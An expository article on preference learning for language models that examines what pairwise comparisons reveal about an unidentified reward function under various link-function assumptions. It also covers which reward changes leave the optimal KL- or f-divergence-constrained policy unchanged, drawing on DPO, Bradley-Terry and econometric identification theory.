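# Learning the best policy from preferences when the reward function cannot be identified

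## Rewards, links and policies in preference learning

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on people's choices between alternatives, rather than on numerical scores or example answers. Developers use it to adjust large language models after their initial training, partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, judgments of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Most of these methods assume that these choices depend on a hidden number, the reward, which measures how good each response is. Many different rewards fit the same choices equally well, and collecting more choices does not narrow them down to one. But the purpose of training is usually to produce a better model, not to find the reward, so it does not matter which reward is true if every reward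 that fits the choices leads to the same best model.

### One comparison

Suppose a user asks a language model why the sky is blue. The question is the prompt, x. The model produces two responses: A, a plain explanation in two sentences, and B, a page of physics. A person reads both and picks A. A typical dataset contains thousands of records of such comparisons, each with the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but no score.

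The usual model of such data assigns each response a reward r(x, y), where y stands for the response. Let r(x, A) be 2 and r(x, B) be 1. If people always picked the response with the higher reward, everyone would choose A. In practice some choose B, so the model needs a link function F, an increasing function that turns the difference in reward into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = F(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

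Economists motivate this formula by random utility, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) adopts the same interpretation. Each person values a response at its shared reward plus personal noise, and picks the response they value more. F(t) is then the probability that the noise in favour of B exceeds the noise in favour of A by at most t. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model, in which F is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model, which is popular for language models, uses the logistic function F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

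With a reward difference of 1, the logistic link predicts that 73% of people choose A, and the standard probit link predicts 84%. Researchers have to infer rewards from choices, so if 73% of people choose A, they would infer a reward difference of 1 with the logistic link and about 0.62 with the probit link. The inferred reward therefore depends on an assumption about noise, which nobody has observed directly. Kallus leaves the link unspecified because a wrong link can distort the reward and, in turn, the trained model.

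A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability to each response, so a language model is a policy. Suppose for simplicity that A and B are the only possible responses and that the starting model, called the reference policy or π_ref, produces them equally often. A policy that only maximised reward would always answer A. Developers keep the policy closer to π_ref, and Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this. An estimated reward is accurate only for text similar to the text used to estimate it, and a policy trained only to maximise reward can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

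The standard measure of distance from the reference policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Rafailov and colleagues subtract β times this divergence from the average reward, so that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Kallus instead sets a divergence budget κ, the largest average divergence that the policy may have, and allows other measures of divergence besides KL. With KL, both formulations have a solution of the same form:

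π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The developer picks β under a penalty, whereas under a budget β takes whatever value makes the divergence equal to κ, provided that maximising reward alone would exceed the budget. In the example, β = 1 gives a policy that answers A 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11. This matches the share of people who choose A only because β = 1 and the reference policy is even. Halving β raises the probability of A to 88% and the divergence to 0.33. Answering A every time would give a divergence of 0.69, so any budget below 0.69 constrains the policy.

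### Identification and shortage of data

In econometrics, a quantity is identified, roughly, if knowing the whole population from which the data come would be enough to determine it (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). For comparisons, knowing the population means knowing the exact probability of each choice for every prompt and pair of responses that the data cover. Two rewards are observationally equivalent if they can produce the same distribution of choices. When the link is known, both rewards must do so through that link. An unknown link makes more rewards equivalent, because each reward may then be paired with a different link.

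Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the *identification* entry of the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, give a small example with the same structure as a preference comparison, in which a variable has mean μ₁ − μ₂. Observations of the variable determine this difference, but infinitely many pairs of μ₁ and μ₂ share it. Determining the two values requires outside information, such as the knowledge that μ₂ is three times μ₁. Researchers who estimate rewards often shift them so that they average zero at each prompt. This convention selects one of the equivalent rewards but adds no information about what people value.

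None of this depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. The true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 64% and 82%, so the reward difference is uncertain too. A million people would narrow the range to within about a tenth of a percentage point on either side. But even the exact share would fit rewards of 2 and 1 and rewards of 12 and 11 equally well. Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans on this "clear separation" between problems that arise from finite samples and problems that remain with infinitely many observations. Koopmans described full knowledge of the distribution as a limit that observation can approach but never reach. Assuming that knowledge isolates the second kind of problem, so studies of identification, as Manski (1992) describes them in *Identification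 Problems in the Social Sciences*, ask what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Lewbel adds that this question comes logically before estimation, because no estimator can converge on a quantity that the data do not identify.

A function of an unidentifiable quantity can still be identifiable. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, note that the textbook definition concerns the parameters of a statistical model, and ask whether data can identify anything else. Dufour and Hsiao's definition already covers functions of parameters. It counts a function as identifiable if all observationally equivalent parameter values give it the same value. The difference μ₁ − μ₂ is therefore identifiable, although neither mean is. A best policy is a function of the reward, so it is identifiable if all observationally equivalent rewards give the same best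 policy.

### Ambiguity of the data and tolerance of the task

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this condition into a general test for learning from human feedback. Let f be the function that takes a reward to the data it would generate in unlimited supply, and let g be the function that takes a reward to the answer some task requires. The data suffice for the task if, for any two rewards r₁ and r₂,

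f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

A learning algorithm observes f(r*), where r* is the true reward. With enough data, a sensible algorithm settles on some reward r′ for which f(r′) = f(r*), but the data cannot distinguish r′ from r*. The user is therefore guaranteed the right answer only if g(r′) = g(r*) for every r′ on which the algorithm might settle. Skalse and colleagues define the ambiguity of a data source as the variation in reward that the data cannot reveal, and the ambiguity tolerance of a task as the variation that does not affect its answer. They catalogue both for tasks with many steps, where a reward can change in more ways than in the single-response setting.

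Adding a constant to the reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. If A and B have rewards 2 and 1, adding 10 to each leaves the difference at 1, so every link function predicts the same choices. In the formula for the best policy, the extra 10 multiplies each term exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(10/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the two cancel and the policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results for the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty, even when the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Such a change is called a prompt-wise shift, and this ambiguity in the reward is harmless for policy learning.

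The same ambiguity makes some other tasks impossible to solve. Suppose a service should withhold any response whose reward is below 10. It would withhold both A and B under the first reward and show both under the shifted reward, but no comparison can distinguish the two rewards. Whether an unidentified reward is a problem therefore depends on both the data source and the task.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that a task tolerates the ambiguity of the data whenever its answer can be computed from the data alone. In the Bradley-Terry model, one can write the computation down. If p is the share of people who choose A, the logistic link makes the reward difference equal to log(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

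π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

The right-hand side contains the reference policy, the choice probability and β, and no reward at all.

That calculation assumes a logistic link. If the true link is probit, with the share still at 73% and β at 1, the reward difference falls to 0.62 and the best policy answers A only 65% of the time. The test therefore fails for someone who knows β but not the link, because two rewards fit the same data and lead to different policies. Fixing the divergence budget instead of β removes the disagreement in this two-response example, because β then adjusts to the size of the reward difference. With more prompts and responses, whether fixing the budget is enough depends on further conditions.

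The test's result is only as reliable as the model of choice it assumes. Skalse and colleagues list among the limitations of their analysis that it assumes unlimited data and that people generate the data in the way the algorithm supposes. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. A positive result means that the task is possible in principle, but it doesn't show how many comparisons the task would need.

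### The reward or the policy as the target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established procedure for training language models on preferences, is reward-focused because it recovers a reward and then optimises it. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples to get the reference policy. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a separate neural network that outputs a number for each response. They choose its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to increase the estimated reward minus the KL penalty.

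Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, merges the last two stages. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. This leaves each response with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy to the reference policy, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Kallus drops β and uses the logarithm alone, up to a constant, which is more convenient when β is not known in advance. In the example with β = 1, the implicit reward is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Their difference, the index of the comparison, is 1, which equals the difference in the original rewards. DPO adjusts the policy until β times the index, passed through the logistic link, predicts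 people's choices as well as possible. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents DPO as the simpler and more stable of the two procedures because it needs no explicit reward model and no reinforcement learning. For identification, however, the criterion used to judge a method matters more than how the method is trained. DPO still fits a Bradley-Terry reward, expressed in terms of a policy, and its justification still depends on the logistic link. Policy-focused learning here means judging a method by how far its policy is from the best one, regardless of how accurately it estimates the reward.

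Reward error and policy error can rank the same estimates in opposite order. Suppose the true rewards of A and B are 2 and 1. One method estimates them as 1,002 and 1,001, and another estimates both as 1.5. The first method's rewards are off by 1,000 per response, and the second's by only 0.5. But the first method gives exactly the right policy, while the second leaves the policy at its reference because it gives both responses the same reward. Centring the rewards at each prompt before comparing them would correct the ranking. But we would first have to know that shifting all the rewards at a prompt by the same amount is harmless, and we learn that by looking at the policy.

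Econometrics has mostly tried to estimate the parameters of utility. Daniel McFadden's 1974 work made random utility a practical tool for estimating preferences and welfare from choices. Its logistic link, as Manski recalls in *The ET Interview Professor Charles Manski*, was purely a computational convenience. From 1975 onwards, Manski and others developed estimators that don't require a known link, but these too typically estimated a short list of utility coefficients, under conditions strict enough to identify them. Kallus also leaves the link unknown, but aims to learn the best policy instead of the parameters. The index can then come from a model as flexible as a neural network, and it need not be identified, because a method only has to learn it up to changes that don't alter the best policy within the divergence budget.

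## What comparisons leave undetermined about the reward

How much comparisons can determine about the reward depends on the assumptions about the link function. If the link is known, choice probabilities determine the exact difference in reward between two responses, but if it is unknown, they determine only which differences are larger than others. If people choose without any noise, their choices determine only the ranking of the responses to each prompt.

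### A known link

If the link F is known and strictly increasing, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward. When a share p of people choose A over B,

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = F⁻¹(p)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the link. Two rewards that predict the same choices must therefore have the same differences between all responses to a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other leaves a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. So the two rewards differ by a prompt-wise shift, and the comparisons leave nothing else open.

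The shift can differ from prompt to prompt because people only compare responses to the same prompt. The same problem arises within a prompt if its responses fall into groups that are never compared with each other. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, then adding 10 to the rewards of A and B doesn't change the predicted choice for either pair. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, makes the same point about sports ratings, where two groups of players can't be rated on one scale if no one in one group has played anyone in the other.

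A known link also fixes the scale of the reward, but this scale is assumed rather than learned from the choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a broader one by assuming that the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with scale parameter one. If all rewards and the spread of the noise in people's choices doubled, every choice probability would stay the same. A researcher who knows that the link is logistic, but not how spread out the noise is, can therefore multiply all rewards by any positive number. The multiplier must be the same for every prompt because the same link applies to all of them.

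### The same percentages under different links

The shape of the link matters more than its scale. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B and 99% choose C over D. The table gives the reward differences that four links imply for these percentages. Under the linear link, all noise values within a fixed range are equally likely, while under the Cauchy link, extreme values are common.

| Link | Difference at 70% | Difference at 99% | Ratio |
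|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.200 | 0.490 | 2.5 |
| Probit | 0.524 | 2.326 | 4.4 |
| Logistic | 0.847 | 4.595 | 5.4 |
| Cauchy | 0.727 | 31.821 | 43.8 |

Each link has its own unit, so only the ratios of the differences are comparable. The second difference is 5.4 times the first with the logistic link and 4.4 times with the probit link, so changing the unit cannot reconcile them. For example, dividing the logistic differences by the logistic distribution's standard deviation of 1.81 gives 0.47 and 2.53, which still don't match the probit values. Extreme noise is more common under the logistic link, so winning 99% of the time takes a larger advantage in reward.

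The two percentages do not determine the ratio between the reward differences. For any two positive numbers, the second larger than the first, some increasing curve passes through 70% at the first and 99% at the second. We can infer from the data that C beats D by more than A beats B, but how much more depends on the link function the researcher chose.

### An unknown link

Let m be any strictly increasing function with m(−d) = −m(d), so that swapping the two responses only changes the sign. If we replace every reward difference d with m(d), and the link F with a new link that first undoes m and then applies F, the probability is still F(d). Doubling all rewards is the simplest case, with m(d) = 2d. Comparisons by themselves therefore determine reward differences only up to an increasing transformation. Kallus states this ambiguity in terms of the index, the difference in implicit reward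 between the two responses.

The transformed differences must still be the differences of some reward, which rules out many transformations. Suppose three responses to a prompt have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. People choose the middle response over the worst 60% of the time (a difference of 1), the best over the middle 70% (a difference of 2), and the best over the worst 80% (a difference of 3).

Rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5 fit these choices equally well. Their differences are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, which come in the same order, so another increasing link can assign them the same three percentages. No shift or change of scale turns one set of rewards into the other. Rewards of 0, 2 and 3 rank the responses the same way but do not fit, because they put the larger difference between the worst and middle responses, where people are less decisive. No increasing link can give 60% to a difference of 2 and 70%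 to a difference of 1.

Even when the link function is unknown, comparisons determine the ranking of reward differences as well as the ranking of responses. This includes differences at separate prompts, as long as the same link applies to all of them. Each extra response adds sums that any transformation of the differences must preserve, and with enough variety in the comparisons, only a change of scale preserves them all. If the link could vary from one comparison to the next, the comparisons would no longer determine the ranking of differences.

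The argument also requires the link to be strictly increasing. Yamasaki's model learns the link from the data, and the fitted link can have flat stretches, where equal win probabilities don't imply equal rating differences. For example, two players with different ratings can each have exactly a 50% chance of winning.

### Choices without noise

If everyone always picks the response with the higher reward, the link is a step function that gives 0% to any negative difference in reward and 100% to any positive one. Even a researcher who knows this link exactly can't invert it, because differences of 0.01 and 100 produce the same unanimous choice. The researcher can recover only the order of the responses to each prompt. Any increasing transformation of the reward fits the choices, and the transformation can differ from prompt to prompt. Rewards of 0, 2 and 3, which the noisy choices in the last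 example ruled out, would now fit.

Noise in people's choices gives information about the size of reward differences, because people choose the lower-reward option less often when the difference is larger. Skalse and colleagues call one data source strictly less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other does, and some additional pairs. By that standard, noisy choices with a single unknown link function are less ambiguous than perfectly consistent ones.

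Yamasaki describes a family of links, proposed by the statistician Hal Stern, that runs from pure chance to perfect consistency. Two players score points at random, at rates that depend on their strength, and the first to reach s points wins. Setting s = 1 gives the logistic link. As s grows, luck averages out, the stronger player almost always wins, and the link approaches a step function. In that limit, choices reveal which option has the higher reward but not by how much. Stern's formula also allows s below one, and as s approaches zero every contest becomes a coin toss, so choices reveal nothing about the reward.

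Fitting a logistic link to unanimous choices gives no finite estimate of the difference in reward, because the logistic curve never reaches 100% and a larger difference always fits better. For this reason, Yamasaki's conditions for a unique fit exclude players who win or lose every match.

### How a wrong link biases the reward

Suppose the true link function is F, but a researcher assumes G. If one option's reward exceeds another's by d, it is chosen with probability F(d), and the researcher infers a difference of G⁻¹(F(d)). If this is a constant times d, only the scale is wrong. Otherwise, some differences are stretched more than others, and collecting more comparisons brings the estimates closer to these distorted values, not the true ones.

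Kallus tested the effect on simulated choices. His link averages two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other shifted right by the same amount. At the largest shift, 1.5, a reward difference of 1 gives a 56% chance of winning and a difference of 2 gives 94%. Assuming a logistic link, one would infer differences of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second would look more than eleven times as large as the first instead of twice as large. Kallus ran DPO, which assumes a logistic link, 1,000 times on 1,000 simulated comparisons each. DPO performed well without any shift, but the average reward of its policies fell as the shift grew, although the divergence budget stayed the same. The experiment shows that a badly wrong link can lower the reward of the learned policy, but Kallus chose this link for the test and did not estimate it from people's choices.

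Assuming the wrong link can even reverse the inferred order of two responses. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true rewards of 2 for A, 1.9 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C, and the true link is probit. People compare A with D, D with C, and B with C, and the first response in each pair wins 84.1%, 84.1% and 97.1% of the time. A researcher who assumes a logistic link infers reward differences of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.52. The first two differences put A 3.34 above C, but B is 3.52 above C, so the researcher wrongly ranks B above A. The logistic model reproduces all three percentages exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal the error. Without assuming a link, the researcher could not rank A and B from these comparisons. Comparing them directly would show that A ranks higher, because 54% of people would choose it.

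When there are more comparisons and the true link isn't logistic, a logistic model usually can't reproduce every percentage. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the usual fitting procedure then converges to the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the comparisons in the data. Pairs that appear more often count for more, so the inferred reward depends on which pairs the developers collected, even with unlimited data and unchanging preferences.

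### Whether real choices fit the logistic link

Practitioners usually defend the logistic link as an approximation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that using the model does not imply that human values are literally logistic, and lists fatigue, differing expertise and disagreement about values among the other influences on the labels.

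The approximation can be tested because reward differences add. Under the logistic link, the log-odds of a choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the reward difference, so the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must sum to the log-odds of A over C. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that some reward fits all the choices at a prompt exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

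Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes, excluding ties, on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry model. Chance alone would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time. But the misfit was small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and the evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side.

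Xing concludes that no single score per model can explain the votes. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the test uses log-odds and so assumes a logistic link. If each model had a single score but the true link were not logistic, the log-odds would also fail to add up.

A larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate these explanations. It used 1.8 million Arena votes to compare the log-odds from two models' direct matchups with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. For models from different families, the two agreed almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.99 where the Bradley-Terry model predicts 1. They differed for related models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same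 model, the fitted log-odds were 1.37 times what the difference in their scores predicted.

A single wrong link function does not seem to explain this pattern. A wrong link function shared by all comparisons would distort unrelated pairs as much as related pairs with similar score differences. But when Bakshi and colleagues matched the two groups on score differences, the unrelated pairs still had slopes between 0.98 and 1.00. The misfit depends on which models people compare, so replacing the logistic curve with another single curve would not remove it. One explanation that Bakshi and colleagues consider is that similar answers share much of their noise, which cancels when people compare them.

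The slope of 0.99 is good evidence that log-odds roughly add up for unrelated models, but it does little to show whether the logistic link is better than the probit, because the two are nearly interchangeable for moderate percentages. The difference implied by a 75% win rate is 2.71 times the difference implied by a 60% win rate under the logistic link, and 2.66 times under the probit. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time and the probit predicts 85.3%. Detecting that gap would take about 8,000 votes between A and C, even if the other two percentages were known exactly. The choice of link matters most for lopsided comparisons, which were missing from Xing's data, where the most one-sided pair had a win rate of about 86%.

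It is also unclear how far the Arena results carry over to reward models. Arena scores measure a language model across all prompts, while r(x, y) rates one response to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues suspect the same problem affects reward models, because training data often pair two responses from the same model. In an older dataset of human judgments about summaries, they found such pairs were 1.17 times as decisive as predicted. The effect was not clear in the training portion alone, and they regard the question as unresolved.

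A logistic model can fit preference data well without reflecting how people choose. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two separate sources, the Bradley-Terry model fits the resulting data exactly. A developer could create such a dataset by labelling a strong model's answers as preferred and a weak model's as rejected. The fitted reward would then be the logarithm of the strong model's probability of producing a response divided by the weak model's. It would not measure anyone's values or the noise in their choices.

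Outside language models, Yamasaki estimates the link function instead of fixing it in advance. His method alternates between estimating the players' strengths and fitting an increasing curve that turns differences in strength into win probabilities. He reports that it could improve predictions and rankings for Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. These results show that the logistic curve is not a safe default for every kind of comparison, though they can't establish how people judge text.

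### Parameters, rewards and indices

"Unidentified" can describe a network's parameters, the reward function or the index, and the causes differ. A neural network's parameters are unidentified even when the function it computes is known exactly, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. This ambiguity does not come from preference data, and knowing the link does not remove it. It matters when a study aims to measure the parameters themselves, as with utility coefficients in econometrics, but not when only the network's outputs are needed.

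Even with a known link, comparisons do not identify the reward function, because adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged. This prompt-wise shift cancels in the index, which is the difference in reward divided by β. Comparisons therefore identify the index when both the link and β are known, which is the case DPO relies on.

If the link is unknown, the index is not identified either. Changing β affects predicted choices in the same way as stretching the link, so the data cannot separate the two. The data may also leave other increasing transformations undetermined.

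The table below lists what comparisons determine about the reward under each assumption when people compare every pair of responses to each prompt. The last column gives another set of rewards that would fit the same choices as 0, 1 and 3 in the three-response example.

| Assumption about choices | What comparisons determine | What they leave open | Alternative to 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, strictly increasing link | Every reward difference within a prompt | A shift for each prompt | 10, 11, 13 |
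| Link of known shape, unknown spread of noise | Ratios of reward differences | A shift for each prompt and one multiplier for all rewards | 0, 2, 6 |
| Unknown, strictly increasing link, the same for all comparisons | The order of reward differences, within and between prompts | A shift for each prompt and any increasing transformation of the differences that still yields a reward | 0, 1, 2.5 |
| No noise | The order of responses within each prompt | Any increasing transformation of the reward, separately for each prompt | 0, 2, 3 |

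## Which changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged

Comparisons can leave the reward partly undetermined, but whether this matters depends on what a developer means by the best policy. It may be the policy that maximises reward alone, reward minus a fixed-weight penalty for diverging from the reference policy, or reward subject to a limit on that divergence. Which changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged depends on which definition the developer uses.

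The same example works for all three. A prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time.

### Maximising reward alone

Without a penalty or a budget, the best policy always gives the third response. This policy stays the same under any change that still gives the third response the highest reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 lead to the same policy, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and 2, which reverse the order of the two worse responses. The change can also differ from prompt to prompt. If two responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of the two is equally good.

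Even when choices are perfectly consistent and so reveal only the ranking of the responses, they are enough to find this policy. But developers rarely want a policy that differs so much from the reference.

### Maximising reward minus a fixed penalty

Suppose the developer fixes β and maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. At one prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

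Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Now let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Merging the two sums turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy has an objective value lower by β times its divergence from π*.

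With β = 1, the exponentials of the three rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Dividing each by their sum gives the policy (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), whose divergence from the reference is 0.266.

Adding the same amount b(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x raises every policy's average reward at that prompt by b(x), so the best policy stays the best. This holds under any penalty that depends only on the policy and the reference, not just under a KL penalty.

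Scale does matter. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number a has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by a, because

a · reward − β · divergence = a · [reward − (β/a) · divergence]

If the rewards double to 0, 2 and 4 while β stays at 1, the policy becomes (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) and its divergence rises to 0.658. Doubling β as well restores the first policy. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, optimising the doubled rewards with β still at 1 lowers the penalised objective from 1.309 to 1.193. Because β is measured in units of reward per unit of divergence, a developer who doesn't know the unit of reward can't tell whether β = 1 penalises divergence heavily or lightly.

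### Maximising reward within a budget

When the developer instead caps the average divergence across prompts at κ, shifts and changes of scale both leave the best policy unchanged. Replacing r(x, y) with a·r(x, y) + b(x), where a is positive, changes each policy's average reward to a times its old value plus the average of b(x). That average is the same for all policies, so the new reward ranks them exactly as the old one did. The cap does not depend on the reward, so it allows the same policies as before, and the best of them is the same.

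Kallus uses the closed form to prove that replacing the reward r with a·r + b leaves the best policy unchanged. If the temperature β meets the budget for r, then aβ meets it for a·r + b, because (a·r + b)/(aβ) differs from r/β only by b/(aβ), which normalisation removes.

For any budget that constrains the policy, exactly one β gives a divergence equal to the budget. The divergence falls steadily towards zero as β grows. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the one that always gives the top response, whose divergence in the example is log 3, or 1.099.

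The table lists the policies for the example. The last column gives each policy's average reward when the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Rewards used | β | Policy | Divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.266 | 1.575 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.266 | 1.575 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.851 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.266 | 1.575 |
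| 0, 1, 4 | 2.34 | 0.124, 0.190, 0.686 | 0.266 | 1.563 |

The last row shows that the order of the responses is not enough for this target. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 keep the order but put the middle response too close to the worst one, so the policy produces the middle response too rarely. The loss is 0.013, about 2% of what the best policy gains over the reference. Rewards of 0, 99 and 100 also keep the order, but they make the top two responses look almost equally good. The resulting policy is (0.040, 0.474, 0.486), which loses 0.13, more than a fifth of the gain.

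If choices were noisy and the same link function converted reward differences into choice probabilities for every pair, people would pick the middle response over the worst exactly as often as they pick the best over the middle. Only equally spaced rewards fit that pattern, so it would rule out both alternatives.

The multiplier must also be the same for every prompt. Suppose two equally common prompts both have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but a developer uses 0, 2 and 4 for the second. With an average budget of 0.266, a single β of about 1.52 applies to both. The policy is (0.150, 0.290, 0.560) for the first prompt and (0.054, 0.200, 0.747) for the second. The second uses about three times as much divergence as the first, although their true rewards are the same. The average true reward is 0.024 lower than it would be if the developer used the true rewards for both prompts.

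If the developer knows the reward, choosing between a penalty and a budget makes little difference, because each β corresponds to a budget. If the scale of the reward is unknown, setting a budget changes the target to a policy that doesn't depend on the scale. The drawback is that the policy moves equally far from the reference however little there is to gain. Rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 lead to the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under the same budget, whereas a penalty with β = 1 would leave the policy almost at the reference for the smaller rewards. The developer therefore has to decide how far the policy may move without knowing how much the move will gain.

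### Other measures of divergence

KL is one of a family of measures called f-divergences. Each comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, applied to the ratio of the new probability to the old one and averaged over the reference policy:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL. To find the best policy, introduce a multiplier λ(x) for the requirement that the probabilities at each prompt add up to one, and set the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y | x) to zero. This gives r(x, y) − β f′(π/π_ref) − λ(x) = 0, and therefore

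π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · (f′)⁻¹((r(x, y) − λ(x))/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f. For KL, the inverse is an exponential, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, also give a version that divides by a normalising factor outside the inverse, but that version is correct only for KL.

Shifting or rescaling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged under a budget for every divergence in the family, since the proof used nothing specific to KL. The best policy still depends on which divergence is used. Swapping the two policies inside KL gives the forward KL divergence, with f(u) = −log u. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the best policy under forward KL is (0.133, 0.220, 0.647), which gives the worst response more probability than the best policy under ordinary KL does. Wang and colleagues saw a similar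 trade-off when they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Training with ordinary KL gave 67% on their accuracy measure and the least varied responses, while forward KL gave 54% and the most varied.

The formula also requires f′ to fall without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, which ensures that every response the reference produces keeps some probability. Both forms of KL meet this condition, but the chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², does not. With rewards of 0, 3 and 6 and β = 1, it gives the policy (0, 0.25, 0.75), and lowering the worst response's reward to −100 would not change that policy. So even more changes to the reward leave this policy unchanged, but we can no longer tell from it how bad the worst response is.

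*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that combines the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared term penalises straying from the data more strongly than KL does, and the KL term keeps every probability above zero. If z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, the implicit reward is then z + log z instead of log z.

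### From the best policy back to the reward

When the condition on f′ holds, the closed form also works in reverse. Define the implicit reward as h(x, y) = f′(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β h(x, y) + λ(x)

For KL, this is the formula behind direct preference optimization, with λ(x) as the prompt-wise shift. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a prompt-wise shift, which leaves the best policy unchanged, can turn any reward into β times the logarithm of a policy's ratio to the reference.

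The reversed formula also shows that no other changes preserve the best policy. If two rewards lead to the same policy, they have the same h. With a fixed penalty they also have the same β, so they can differ only by a prompt-wise shift. Under a budget that constrains both, each reward has its own β, so one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a prompt-wise shift. The only exception is that the rewards of responses the reference never produces can change freely, because giving those responses any probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

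Suppose now that people compare responses y₁ and y₀, and that their choices follow a link F. The shift λ(x) cancels from the difference in reward, which leaves β* times the index t, where β* is the temperature that meets the budget for the true reward:

P(y₁ chosen over y₀) = F(β* · t) = Ψ(t), where Ψ(u) = F(β*u)

The link F is unknown, so Ψ is also an unknown increasing function, and the model no longer needs a separate β*. This is a single-index model, in which the prompt and both responses affect the choice probability only through t.

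Two explanations of the same choices illustrate this. In the first, the rewards are 0, 2 and 4 and the link is logistic. In the second, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but the noise has half the spread, so the link is twice as steep. Under both, people choose the best response over the middle one 88% of the time. With a budget of 0.266, β* is 2 in the first and 1 in the second, and the index for this comparison is 1 in both. The explanations differ in the reward and the noise but have the same t, Ψ and best policy.

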